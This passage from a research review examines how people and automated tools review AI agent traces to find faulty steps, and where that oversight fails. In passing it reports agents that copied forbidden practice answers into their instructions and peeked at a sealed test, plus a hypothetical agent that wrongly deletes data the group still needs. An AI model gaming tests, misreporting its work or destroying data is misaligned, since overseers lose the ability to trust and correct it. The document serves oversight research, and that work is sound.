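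A reviewer could use it to search the tidying run for "deleted data that the group still needs". That would probably bring up steps that remove files, including some whose commands she didn't know. But the text of step 287 contains only a path, which doesn't show that the group was still using the directory, so the search could return all 25 deletions without ranking the mistaken one higher.

STAIRS had neither of these methods, so 20% is not a good estimate of what a current tool would find. But the lawyers' false confidence could still occur with newer tools, because a search by meaning also returns plausible results without showing what it missed. A reviewer can only check for missed steps by reading some that the search didn't return.

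### Which tasks favored which starting point

Search did best when people had a description of a topic and had to collect documents about it, as in the SimSearch comparison. It did badly when they needed nearly all the relevant documents and the writers had used unpredictable words, as in Blair and Maron's study. That study had no comparison group that began with an overview, so it doesn't show that people would have found more that way. In the study by Pirolli and colleagues, people who began with an overview found about half as many relevant documents as those who searched.

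People extending a survey of papers did better with Apolo, which starts from known papers, than with Google Scholar, although Apolo's smaller collection may explain part of the gain. Fluid dynamics researchers who knew their simulations well chose to start from details, but no one measured whether they worked better that way. No comparative study supports Keim's revised mantra either.

The overview most clearly helped people learn what a collection contained. It may also have taught them useful search words, which the lawyers lacked.

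## Experiments in which people checked agent runs

Since 2025, several research groups have watched people read real agent traces, which is more direct evidence than studies of people searching legal files or newspaper names. Most compared a new viewer with a plain log, and the studies were small, with 5 to 20 participants. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies run for Microsoft Research, each with twelve people. These come closest to testing whether a reviewer notices that something went wrong.

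All three experiments used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser on the user's behalf. Its viewer lists every action under the part of the plan it belongs to, and the user can fold each group of actions into a short summary. Clicking an action shows the screenshot from that moment. The final answer appears at the end of the trace.

### Errors that got past people

In the first study, employees of a large technology firm who were familiar with agents gave Magentic-UI three tasks to do at the same time: put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The users could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical errors, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of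 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

In the failed pizza order, the user had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the trace, the cart held three items, and the user believed this, but it held only two. In most of the failed recipe lists, the agent had not scrolled down to the site's appetizer section, although the section's heading was on the screen.

In the aquarium task, the agent's most common error was estimating the youth price, which it did in six runs because it couldn't find the real one. Only three of the six users noticed, and none of those three got the right total. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents have their own prices. Two users found this out, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

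The guessed price resembles the wrong path at step 112 of the tidying run. In both cases the agent got one value wrong early on, and later steps used it with no sign of an error. In the run with the guessed price, the final total looked normal.

Many of the users mainly checked the final answer, and some opened the trace only if something in the answer seemed unlikely. One described starting with the summary and clicking for more detail when it showed signs of inaccuracy, which is "overview first, details on demand" in practice. This method catches an error only if the summary shows signs of it. Another user saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. Nine of the twelve complained that the text, plans or screenshots were long-winded, repetitive or hard to understand.

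These error rates measure the combined performance of the person and the agent. Without a second viewer for comparison, we can't tell how much of the error came from the trace and how much from difficult tasks or from doing three things at once.

### A flowchart, cited text and a checklist

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three ways of summarizing a trace. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, imagined that they had given the agent a task and come back after it finished. They rated its answer as correct, incorrect, or "insufficient information". The full trace was always available beside the summary.

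The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The cited text gave the answer and a short justification, with underlined phrases that the reader could click to see the supporting screenshots. The checklist showed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside those the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a family buying a museum membership would bring no guests, but it left out the order of events.

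The researchers made all the summaries by hand and deliberately followed the trace even where it was wrong. If the agent wrongly claimed in the trace to have met a requirement, the researchers still ticked it. Participants therefore saw roughly what they would get from software that summarizes an agent's own account.

| | Flowchart | Cited text | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 39% | 52% | 65% |
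| Right answers accepted | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average seconds on a wrong answer | 427 | 294 | 542 |
| Average seconds on a right answer | 320 | 574 | 492 |

The ranking in the top row is uncertain because the percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments. Each summary also came with its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the checklist may have been paired with the errors that were easiest to spot. The researchers describe the study as exploratory and point out the imbalance. The times include thinking aloud and typing a reason.

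The checklist took the longest, at 525 seconds per task overall, compared with about 390 for each of the others. People using it went back to the original trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited text. The checklist may have worked partly because it left people unsatisfied, so they looked at the evidence themselves. The study can't separate that effect from the value of the list itself.

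When people ranked the three summaries and the ordinary Magentic-UI trace by preference, the checklist came first on average and the ordinary trace last. Eight of them also ranked the four by how much they would help in checking an answer. The ordinary trace came first, because of its detail, and the flowchart last. People in the experiments on maps and articles liked having an overview whether or not it helped, but the people here seem to have recognized that the display they liked least was useful for checking answers.

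### Why a sensible process reassured people

When people accepted a wrong answer, they most often said it was because the agent's process seemed reasonable. Six of the twelve gave a reason like this. One wrote that the agent had visited the right website and its staff directory, which seemed logical. Another wrote that the steps followed from the plan, "so I would believe it is correct".

The reasoning fails because a good run and a bad run can have the same outline. An agent that opens the right page, finds the table and copies the wrong row has followed the same steps as one that copies the right row. An outline lets the reader judge the plan but not how well the agent carried it out. One participant said the flowchart would not reveal an error unless a whole step rested on a wrong assumption.

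Some invented numbers show how little a sensible outline should count for. Suppose that 30% of an agent's runs contain a fault, that every sound run has a sensible outline, and that 90% of the faulty runs have one too. After reading a sensible outline, a reviewer should put the chance of a fault at

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.27 / 0.97 ≈ 0.28

She has learned almost nothing, yet she is likely to feel much safer. The 20-line summary of the tidying run is an example, since a careful agent would also have listed the files, found duplicates, cleaned up old data and sorted the rest.

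Visible evidence reassured people in much the same way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because they could see the information they would have relied on themselves. Others did not open all the screenshots behind a claim, or believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

Still, knowing the agent's process helped some people find errors. One task depended on a review by someone with a child, and a participant caught the error because the flow had no step for reading the review to check this. Another participant compared the agent's route with the one they would have taken and looked more closely where they differed. An outline can reveal a missing step or a strange detour, but it stays the same when the agent makes a slip inside an ordinary step, such as the missing "_old" at step 112.

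People were also uncomfortable without seeing the process. One participant found the context of the checklist "very torn apart", and another didn't know how to fit its separate items into a decision. The cited text sometimes showed the steps out of order, which bothered a participant who wanted to find the earliest error, since everything after it would be unreliable.

People who had been misled by outlines still asked for an overview from which they could go down to the details. They wanted to scan a run quickly and see where a detail belonged and what depended on it. This is reasonable even if the overview doesn't reveal the fault, because a reviewer who comes across step 287 needs to know what happened around it to tell whether the group still wanted survey_2025.

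They also wanted to know what the agent had not done. Six people praised the list of assumptions, one of them because it raised other possible options. Another person ranked the checklist first because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other summaries conveyed unjustified confidence.

However, showing the options that an agent didn't take can give reviewers more to read. *Atlas* (2026) describes a viewer for research agents that leads the user through a run step by step and marks the directions that the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, along with the agent's recorded reasons. Fourteen people used it to make sense of runs on research goals they had chosen themselves. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average, and a typical run had 16 turns, 22 options that the agent had put off and 6 that it had ruled out.

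### A checklist linked to the trace

For their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the trace. Each requirement was marked with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had left it uncertain, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled the trace to the supporting passage and highlighted it in the text and the screenshot. The interface also showed a short summary of the agent's path, but most people ignored it.

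Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and the tasks across participants, which they had not done for the three summaries. They gave participants about five minutes for each answer, let them use a web browser freely, and had them rate their confidence from 1 to 7.

| | Ordinary trace | Linked checklist | Effect size (95% interval) |
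|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were correct | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Seconds per judgment | 233 | 221 | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Seconds, when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 | 230 | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, all judgments | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence, when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. In the last row, the unrounded averages differ by 1.18 points and the spread is about 1.34, which gives 0.88 before the correction and 0.85 after it. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

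These results are largely inconclusive. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, and the one for overall time includes very large effects in either direction. The 41 seconds people saved when rejecting wrong answers could also be due to chance. Only the rise in confidence among people who accepted a wrong answer has an interval that excludes zero, and its lower end is 0.01. That comparison covers just 22 judgments, some by the same people, and is one of several the researchers made, so the rise is more a reason for concern than an established result.

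The gain in accuracy is also less useful to a reviewer than it looks, because the linked checklist didn't help people catch more wrong answers. Each interface produced 48 judgments, 24 of them on wrong answers. By counts worked back from the published averages, people rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. They accepted 22 of the 24 right answers with the ordinary trace and all 24 with the checklist, and those two answers account for the whole gain of four percentage points. People using the checklist also felt surer about the wrong answers they missed.

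Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that letting participants use the browser freely may have evened out the results, because many redid the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life. The researchers also suspect that a column of green ticks, some of which were wrong, raised participants' confidence.

People's choice of what to check probably mattered too. Nine of the twelve checked things with a clear right answer, such as the arithmetic, and people who did this often missed an error in another part of the process. One thought there were too many requirements to check them all. People cited a reasonable process as evidence less often with the list than with the flowchart, the cited text or the unlinked checklist, but the list could still reassure them in the same way. One participant found that the planning steps, requirements and assumptions each made sense,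 and concluded that the result was correct.

A checklist for the tidying run might include the line "delete only superseded copies". The agent misidentified the file it deleted as a superseded copy, so its trace would support ticking that line. The line "survey_2025 is still there" would catch the mistake if the software checked the disk instead of the trace. Anthropic draws this distinction between the trace and the outcome, and the checklists in these studies relied on the trace.

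The participants also had an easier assignment than the reviewer. They judged a final answer and gave a reason, but did not have to name the faulty step. Someone who redid the task in the browser and got a different total could correctly reject the answer without knowing where the agent went wrong. Judging only the final answer would not catch an agent that builds the project as asked but destroys weeks of work to free disk space. All the participants worked for one firm and had used agents before, so people with less experience might do worse.

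### Looking things up in a run

Other groups found much larger gains, mostly on questions with a definite answer somewhere in the trace. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested a viewer that divides a run into a color-coded feed of the agent's activity, a timeline, a debugging log and a terminal record. They compared it with the Hermes Dashboard, the agent's own viewer, which contained the same information.

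Eight people each read two runs, one in each viewer, and answered 14 or 15 questions about each run. Five types of question covered what the agent did overall, how it spent its time, which files it produced, what it did in the terminal, and how to debug the run. People took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. They were faster with AgentGUI on all five types, but the difference was statistically significant only for questions about how the agent spent its time (59 seconds faster) and which files it produced (74 seconds faster). Accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, but one score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of that gap.

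The study had only eight participants, but Zhao and colleagues used a test that suits small groups. It calculates how often randomly swapping the viewer labels within each person's results would produce an average difference at least as large as the observed one. With eight people, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign the labels. The result for time questions, p = 0.008, is 2 in 256, the lowest value the test can give, and it can occur only if all eight people were faster with AgentGUI. The overall difference in time has p = 0.023, or 6 in 256, which is also fairly convincing.

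The gain in speed therefore looks real, but it was a gain in looking things up. The quiz even gave the location of the relevant information in the viewer, so the task was close to what Shneiderman calls known-item search.

The researchers could have used two of the runs for a harder test by asking people only whether the agent had done anything wrong. In one run, the agent was improving a set of instructions for answering medical questions. It copied the answers to the practice questions into the instructions, which its task forbade, and scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. In the other, the agent scored itself twice on a test that was supposed to stay sealed. The researchers knew about both incidents.

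*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) reports the largest difference in any of these studies. The program draws a run as a graph, colors the steps by phase, and merges repeated commands into one item. Five people had ten minutes to find, among 25 runs, one that matched each of five descriptions, such as a command that the agent repeated at least 20 times or an output of more than 20,000 characters. They got 2 of 25 answers right with a command-line viewer. With the graph they got 21 right, and three of them finished early.

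But everyone used the command-line viewer first, so they had already practiced when they reached the graph. Jyu and colleagues also concede that the tasks may favor a visual search. A short script could count repeated commands or long outputs, and Keim and colleagues recommend using a program instead of a display when it can calculate the answer. The result does support the narrower claim that when people can describe what they are looking for, a tool that makes that property easy to see is far better than scrolling.

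### Saying what went wrong

A few studies asked people to identify errors. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) took ten excerpts from real coding sessions and wrote one multiple-choice question for each, about what the agent was doing, where the error was or what caused it. Twenty people each answered five questions using VibeTrace, the researchers' viewer, which draws the run as a branching diagram, and five using the coding agent's ordinary log. They got 95% right in 44 seconds with the diagram and 76% right in 100 seconds with the log.

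This is good evidence that a diagram helps people understand an excerpt. It is weaker evidence that a diagram helps them find a fault, because readers who are asked about an error already know there is one, and the answer options narrow down where it might be. Someone reviewing a 400-step run has no such options.

One of the study's examples shows what the diagram does well. A user had asked for a web page comparing two techniques, and the page never appeared. The diagram marked three failed steps in red. He clicked on the first, found that a search service had briefly refused the agent's requests, and saw that later searches had worked. The other two steps failed because the agent had no tool for writing files, which he learned from the summary at the end of the run. The software could mark all three steps because they had failed openly. But the command at step 287 succeeded, so it would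 have looked as normal as the steps around it.

Before building VibeTrace, Yan and colleagues interviewed twelve experienced users of coding agents, who doubted agents' summaries of their own work. Such summaries tend to describe what the agent claims to have done, without evidence that anyone can check. The users preferred a record of actions and their effects.

*DiLLS* (2026) describes a viewer that relies more on summaries. It arranges a run by a team of agents in three layers, with the plans at the top, the operations within each action in the middle, and the raw log at the bottom. Some of the information in the upper layers comes from asking the agents how they think they are doing. Twelve people each examined one failed run with this viewer and another with a chronological log, and had 20 minutes to find the errors.

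Participants reported an average of 3.67 failures with the layers and 2.25 with the log. Most of the additional failures were bad planning and skipped actions, which are hard to notice without comparing distant parts of a run. Participants said they had to scroll back and forth in the log to make these comparisons. In this experiment, the overview helped people find the kinds of problems that are visible in an outline.

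The study had no list of true errors, so nobody knows how many of the reported failures were real. With the layers, all three people who examined the same run agreed on 58% of the reported failures, compared with 20% with the log. The layers may have led people to the real failures, or the summaries may have drawn everyone's attention to the same places, just as people who browsed Scatter/Gather's clusters ended up with similar ideas of the collection. Average confidence rose from 3.42 to 4.50 out of 5, but that doesn't show that people were more accurate, because the linked checklist also raised confidence without helping people catch any more wrong answers.

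One participant did open the details, and the summary was useful to her because she disagreed with it. The agents had counted an operation as progress, although it seemed to achieve no more than an earlier plan had. She concluded from the details that the agents hadn't taken into account all they had learned from the previous plans.

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier comparison in which six people diagnosed two failed runs, of 71 and 90 messages. For each run, they were given the correct answer and the agents' wrong answer. For one run, they used AGDebugger, which draws the run as a column of colored blocks, one for each message, and lets the user change an earlier message and restart the agents from there. For the other, they used a version without those features. They described the errors equally well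 with both versions.

The participants spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they changed any message. Five of the six preferred the full version, mainly because they could edit messages. Eight other people then got a list of the known errors and half an hour to steer the agents to the right answer, and two succeeded. They gave the column of blocks an average of 4.1 out of 5 for helpfulness. So people again valued an overview that had no visible effect on their findings, though with six people the comparison could have detected only a very large effect.

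Understanding a run and locating a fault need different tests, and *AgentStepper* reports a study that included both. Twelve people in two groups answered 14 questions about what an agent had done in one run, and separately looked for the bug that made each of two other runs fail. The bugs were in the program that controls the agent, so the second task is a test for the agent's developers. Testing reviewers would require a third kind of task, in which the program works properly and the agent makes a mistake.

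In every study that asked participants to locate errors, they knew or could tell from the question that something had gone wrong. In the two Microsoft studies of finished answers, participants had to decide whether anything was wrong but didn't have to say where. The reviewer of the tidying run has to do both, and none of these experiments tested that combination.

### Searching a trace

Three of the people who tried the flowchart, the cited text and the checklist thought searching the trace in ordinary language would help. A fourth expected such a search to add another layer of "ambiguity [and] mismatch". That doubt is reasonable. The agent may already have misunderstood its task, and its trace may describe its actions wrongly. A search adds two more possible sources of error, the reader's wording and the program's interpretation of it. The lawyers who searched for "accident" had the wording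 problem even though their program interpreted nothing.

Three participants in the linked-checklist study wanted a chat window where they could ask the agent for its reasons. Unlike a search, which returns steps from the record, a chat returns new text, in effect one more summary by the agent.

Another participant in that study compared the requirements to the conditions in a database search. A linked checklist does work somewhat like a set of searches prepared in advance. But each item links to passages related to the agent's claim that it met a requirement, and these may leave out the step that disproves the claim.

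The viewer in *DiLLS* lets people filter operations by keyword, agent or status, and five of the twelve participants used the filters to separate failed actions from successful ones. Some also looked for successful actions or similar failures to help explain a failure, and the designers concluded that the search tools needed improvement. But the viewer had both filters and layered summaries, and the comparison log had neither, so the study can't show what searching contributed. None of these experiments compared a viewer that opens with a search box to one that opens with a summary.

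## Software that looks for the faulty step

A reviewer with a 400-step run can have a language model read it and name the step where the run went wrong, then open the trace there and work outward. This is still a search-first design, but the model picks the starting point, and the reviewer may never look at a step the model passed over. The design therefore depends on the model's recall, which several research groups have measured since 2025.

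### What counts as finding the step

Most of these tests give a model a failed run and check its answer against the step that people labeled as faulty. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two usual measures. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model names the labeled step. Agent accuracy applies to systems in which several agents take turns, and is the share of runs in which the named step belongs to the right agent. Agent accuracy is the easier measure because any step by the right agent counts as correct.

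Some tests also accept near misses. *DeFA* (2026), which describes a method for tracing failures through the dependencies between steps, counts answers within one step and within three steps of the label as well as exact matches. In the tidying run, where the label is step 112, naming step 115 would count under the wider margin. Naming step 287, the deletion, would count under neither, although a reviewer would learn far more from opening the trace there than at step 115.

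*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) sets the margin separately for each run. Its annotators mark the smallest stretch in which every decision is equally defensible as the faulty one, which is 4.3 messages long on average. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) has its software rank all the steps and counts how often the labeled one is among the top five. That measure suits a reviewer willing to open the trace in five places.

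### Three orders of reading

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the test that most later work uses. It has 184 failed runs by teams of agents trying to answer real-world questions. Software assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, which have at most 10 steps each. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a team that engineers designed by hand, and have between 5 and 130 steps.

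Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run, even though most were short. They often had to visit the websites an agent had used to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Each expert was unsure of 15 to 30% of their labels, and the three discussed those until they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the runs to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in three ways. In the first, the model read the whole log at once and named the agent and the step. In the second, it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first step it considered a mistake. In the third, it read the whole log, picked the half it thought contained the mistake, and repeated this with that half until one step was left.

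The table gives the results for the 58 hand-designed runs, averaged over trials in which GPT-4o had the correct answer to the agents' question and trials in which it didn't. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and they determine the cost.

| | Whole log at once | Step by step | Repeated halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right agent | 57.0% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Right step | 4.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% |
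| Within five steps | 43.1% | 33.6% | 36.2% |
| Tokens per run | 17,106 | 87,720 | 34,659 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model needs the whole log to identify the agent at fault but finds the exact step better when it reads the log in small pieces. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. Across 58 runs, the model identified the agent 57% of the time with the whole log and 36% with small pieces, a difference of about 12 runs. The evidence for the second claim is weak, because the model found the step 7.9% of the time with small pieces and 4.4% with the whole log, a difference of only two runs. Random guessing found the step 4.2% of the time.

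The short runs offer only partial support. When GPT-4o had the correct answer to the question, it found the faulty step in 25.5% of them by reading step by step, 24.0% by halving the log and 12.5% by reading the whole log at once. Without the answer, which a reviewer usually doesn't have either, all three methods did worse than guessing (19.1%).

Reading the whole log looks better in the third row of the table, but that row is easier to misread because a margin of five steps on either side covers 11 steps, which is most of the log in the shortest runs. In the longest runs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero at finding the exact step. That group probably has only about a dozen runs, since the 58 runs were divided into five groups by length, but the tidying run is three times as long as any of them.

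### The same orders in a person's hands

These reading orders resemble ways that people read logs, although Zhang and colleagues tested only models. Reading the whole log at once is like reading a trace from beginning to end before judging any step. It isn't the mantra's overview, because nothing has been shortened, and the reader has to remember where in the full log the mistake was.

In step-by-step reading, the model checks each step in order and stops at the first one it judges faulty. A person would more sensibly note a suspicious step and read on to see whether it mattered. The model can't revise its judgment, so the chance of a false alarm grows with each step. If it wrongly flags one sound step in a hundred, the chance that it gets past the 111 steps before the wrong path in the tidying run is 0.99¹¹¹, or about 0.33. It would stop too early about two times in three.

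Of the three methods, halving is the closest to zooming in, except that the reader can never zoom back out. Getting from 400 steps to one takes nine choices. If each choice has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all nine are right is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Halving works very well for finding which change broke a program because programmers can test the program at the midpoint and know for certain which half to search. A trace has no such test unless someone restarts the agent from the midpoint, as Shen and colleagues did to measure the agent's chance of success.

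Zhang and colleagues also combined two of the reading orders. The model read the whole log to pick the agent, then went through only that agent's steps one by one. This is the nearest equivalent of the mantra, since it starts with an overall reading, then filters, then examines the details. The combined method found the right step in 12.3% of the hand-designed runs, the best result, but used 149,177 tokens per run. The set of runs is small, so the gain over plain step-by-step reading is two or three runs.

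None of these methods begins with a query, such as a list of all deletions, so they can't show whether searching would have done better than reading. They also don't try the order that Liang and colleagues set for their annotators, who were told to trace the final answer back through the claims and sources it rests on, then read forward to find the first harmful decision. A reviewer who knows that survey_2025 is missing could work the same way, from the loss back to step 287 and then to step 112.

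### Newer models on longer runs

Liang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with much better models and longer runs. Their collection has 1,243 failed runs by agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. The average run has 73.1 messages and 65.1 thousand tokens, 49.1 thousand of them returned by the agent's tools. A few very long runs raise these averages, and the median run has 43 messages. The model saw the question, the agent's wrong answer and the complete run, but not the right answer, and it couldn't look anything up.

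The table shows how often each model named the exact step. The last two columns give the average time and the tokens read by GPT-5.5 on a sample of 100 runs.

| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | Seconds | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 38.3% | 28.8% | 32.1% | 39 | 69,000 |
| Step by step | 31.3% | 22.7% | 23.1% | 326 | 859,000 |
| Repeated halving | 39.0% | 29.1% | 32.8% | 133 | 203,000 |
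| SearchAuditor | 44.9% | 36.1% | 39.9% | 214 | 276,000 |

Reading step by step, which had been slightly ahead in 2025, came last with all three models and cost the most with two of them. One likely reason is that the models stop too soon. The median fault comes 58% of the way through a run, so a model has to get past many sound steps first. Gemini 3.1 Pro made an average of only 8 calls per run when reading step by step, although the agent makes about 37 decisions in a run. Halving was no better than reading the whole log and took more than three times as long with GPT-5.5.

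SearchAuditor, the researchers' own method, has the model read the whole run three times with different instructions. One reading is unconstrained, one works backward from the requirements of the question, and one goes forward through the agent's decisions. The program then extracts the messages around each step the model proposed in these readings. In a final pass, the model gets these excerpts, the full run and an outline with one line per decision, and chooses the faulty step.

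In effect, the last pass has both an overview and the context of a few search hits. When Liang and colleagues removed the outline and the excerpts on a sample of 300 runs, the exact-step score fell from 49.0% to 44.7%. That is a difference of 13 runs, so some of it may be due to chance, but it suggests that a model can benefit from an outline even when it has the whole text. Removing the forward reading lowered the score by 4.0 points, and removing the backward reading lowered it by 1.3.

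The researchers also tested SearchAuditor's diagnoses without relying on anyone's labels. They took 213 failed runs by the agent Kimi-K2.6 on a different set of questions, restarted each from the step SearchAuditor blamed, and gave the agent SearchAuditor's advice. The agent then got 37 right. Starting over with no advice fixed 20, and restarting from the same step with only a general hint to reconsider fixed 12. Knowing where the mistake was didn't help the agent much unless it also knew what the mistake was. A reviewer may have the same trouble with a tool that highlights a step without giving a reason.

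### Software trained to rank steps

ReCast, published in October 2026, runs the trace through an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, and records the model's internal activations at each step instead of asking for its opinion. Jin and colleagues trained a small network on runs with known faults to turn these activations into a score for each step. They report the exact-step results below for ReCast and for GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model that read the same runs in two of the earlier orders. TraceElephant and Who&When Pro are newer collections of failed runs.

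| Runs | Random guess | Luna, whole log | Luna, step by step | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs | 16.4% | 27.4% | 32.0% | 45.4% |
| Who&When, hand-designed teams | 5.8% | 18.4% | 19.0% | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 12.6% | 14.9% | 29.4% | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 5.9% | 8.2% | 15.9% | 27.0% |
| Who&When Pro | 25.7% | 33.3% | 63.6% | 91.4% |

The 91.4% is the best score in any of these tests, but it is the least useful for predicting how well the network would do on a new agent. Jin and colleagues trained the network on four-fifths of Who&When Pro and tested it on the rest, so it had seen many failures of the same kinds. A random guess was right a quarter of the time, so many of the runs must have only a few steps to choose from. For the other rows, the network learned from a separate collection of 2,540 runs and scored between 27% and 45%.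 A company that has no labeled failures of its own agent should expect a score closer to that range.

Reading step by step beats reading the whole log at once in most of this table, which contradicts Liang and colleagues' result. The difference may come from the length of the runs or the position of the faults, but neither group tested that, so neither result shows that one reading order is better in general.

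*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy elsewhere in this recent work, 50.0%. Its method filters out steps that are unlikely to matter, then uses another program, CORRECT, to choose among the rest. The filter raised CORRECT's score by 8.1 points. The paper's test conditions may differ from ReCast's, so the figures don't show which method is better. The filter is itself a search, and if it removes the faulty step, CORRECT can't choose it.

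A ranked list gives the reviewer more chances to find the faulty step. On the Captain-Agent runs, that step was in ReCast's top five 78.0% of the time and in first place 35.7% of the time. But if one random guess is right about 12.6% of the time, five different guesses should be right about 63% of the time, so the list improves on guessing by much less than 78% suggests. In a run of 400 steps, five random guesses would find the faulty step about once in 80 runs. A list with similar accuracy would be far more useful there, but nobody has shown that the method works at that length.

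Disagreement among annotators also limits these scores. In *LongRCA Bench*, annotators agreed on the step only about 40% of the time, so a model that matches one annotator in 45% of runs may be doing about as well as a second annotator would, and some of its "wrong" answers may be defensible. This disagreement is a reason to prefer spans to single steps.

### Marking spans in deep-research runs

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* tests software on marking every harmful part of a run. It divides runs by research agents into spans, each a stretch of work with one local aim, such as checking a source. A run averages about 12 spans, and several may be wrong, because an agent that accepts an unsupported claim tends to build on it later. The test set, TELBench, has 1,000 runs.

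Precision is the share of marked spans that are really errors, and F1 combines it with recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a run has four error spans and the software marks three spans, two of them correctly, precision is 2/3 (0.67), recall is 2/4 (0.50) and F1 is 0.57. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the software correctly identifies the earliest error span.

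Models that only read the run did badly. The best of them, GPT-5.4, had an F1 of 33.9% and a first-error accuracy of 14.9%. A program called DRIFT did better by keeping track of the agent's claims. It lists each claim with the span that introduced it and the spans that later relied on it, checks whether anything in the run supports it, and marks the spans that treat unsupported claims as settled. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, DRIFT had an F1 of 54.9% and a first-error accuracy of 24.1%.

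In principle, this approach fits the tidying run well. From step 112 on, the agent treats the directory in the settings file as the superseded copy, and never checks. DRIFT could list that belief as a claim, find no support for it, and connect step 112 to step 287. But this would work only if the agent had expressed the belief somewhere in the trace, and a path with a missing ending hardly does so.

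On the 400 runs that the researchers classed as hard, DRIFT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a precision of 68.4% and a recall of 41.2%, and it found the first error in 12.0% of the runs. About two out of three marked spans were real errors, so a reviewer who opened only those spans would have good reason to trust the marks, but she would miss nearly three out of five error spans. The lawyers who searched for "accident" were in a similar position.

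If the software marks a later span that repeats the first error, the reviewer can trace the error back from there. Low first-error accuracy therefore matters less if she treats each mark as a place to start reading. But if the run has only one faulty span and the software misses it, she has no mark to start from.

Every test run in Who&When, SearchAuditor's collection and TELBench contains an error, so the scores don't measure how often the software would report an error in a run that has none. A reviewer who doesn't know whether anything went wrong needs that false alarm rate. ReCast ranks the steps of any run it receives, so even a run without errors would have a top-ranked step.

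### When a model marks and people check

All these scores depend on labels, and labeling is slow. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls tracing a run by hand "prohibitively expensive" and says that labels for the faulty step are often ambiguous. For TELBench and SearchAuditor's collection, models reviewed the runs first and people checked the results. A company's reviewers could work the same way.

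For TELBench, two models from different companies each proposed as many suspect spans as they could, with reasons and references to the evidence. Two experts from a pool of seven then inspected the complete run, with the proposed spans shown in red. They accepted, rejected or revised the proposals, added errors the models had missed, and settled disagreements. Each of the seven experts spent more than 300 hours on the work, so even with the models' help, the 2,790 runs took an average of at least 45 minutes of expert time each.

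Liang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 read each run together with the correct answer and propose a few regions where the error might be. An annotator then checked each region against the trace and could change its boundaries, move the faulty step to an earlier decision, replace the error type or reject the proposal. Four members of the research team divided the runs among themselves, so only one person labeled each run.

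They also dropped 431 of the 1,674 failed runs. In some, the agent's answer was acceptable or the question was faulty. In others, part of the record was missing, the evidence never entered the trace, or several errors were equally to blame. A reviewer still has to deal with runs that failed for two reasons or in which a script hid what it did, so the scores on the remaining runs are probably higher than she should expect on her own runs.

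Having a model mark the run first can also hide what the model missed. An annotator who opens a 73-message run with three highlighted regions will spend most of the time on those regions. The students who read articles in the fisheye version likewise neglected the sections it had shrunk. If the model misses the real fault and the annotator accepts a plausible later symptom, that symptom becomes the official answer. A tested model that makes the same mistake is then scored as correct.

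As a precaution, Liang and colleagues used a marking model that was not among the three they tested. However, the marker, Claude Opus 4.6, comes from the same company as Claude Opus 4.8, which they did test, and the two could share blind spots. There is no sign in the scores that this helped Opus 4.8, which did worse than GPT-5.5 with every method. TELBench's design gives better protection, since its experts had to inspect the whole run and two models are less likely than one to miss a span.

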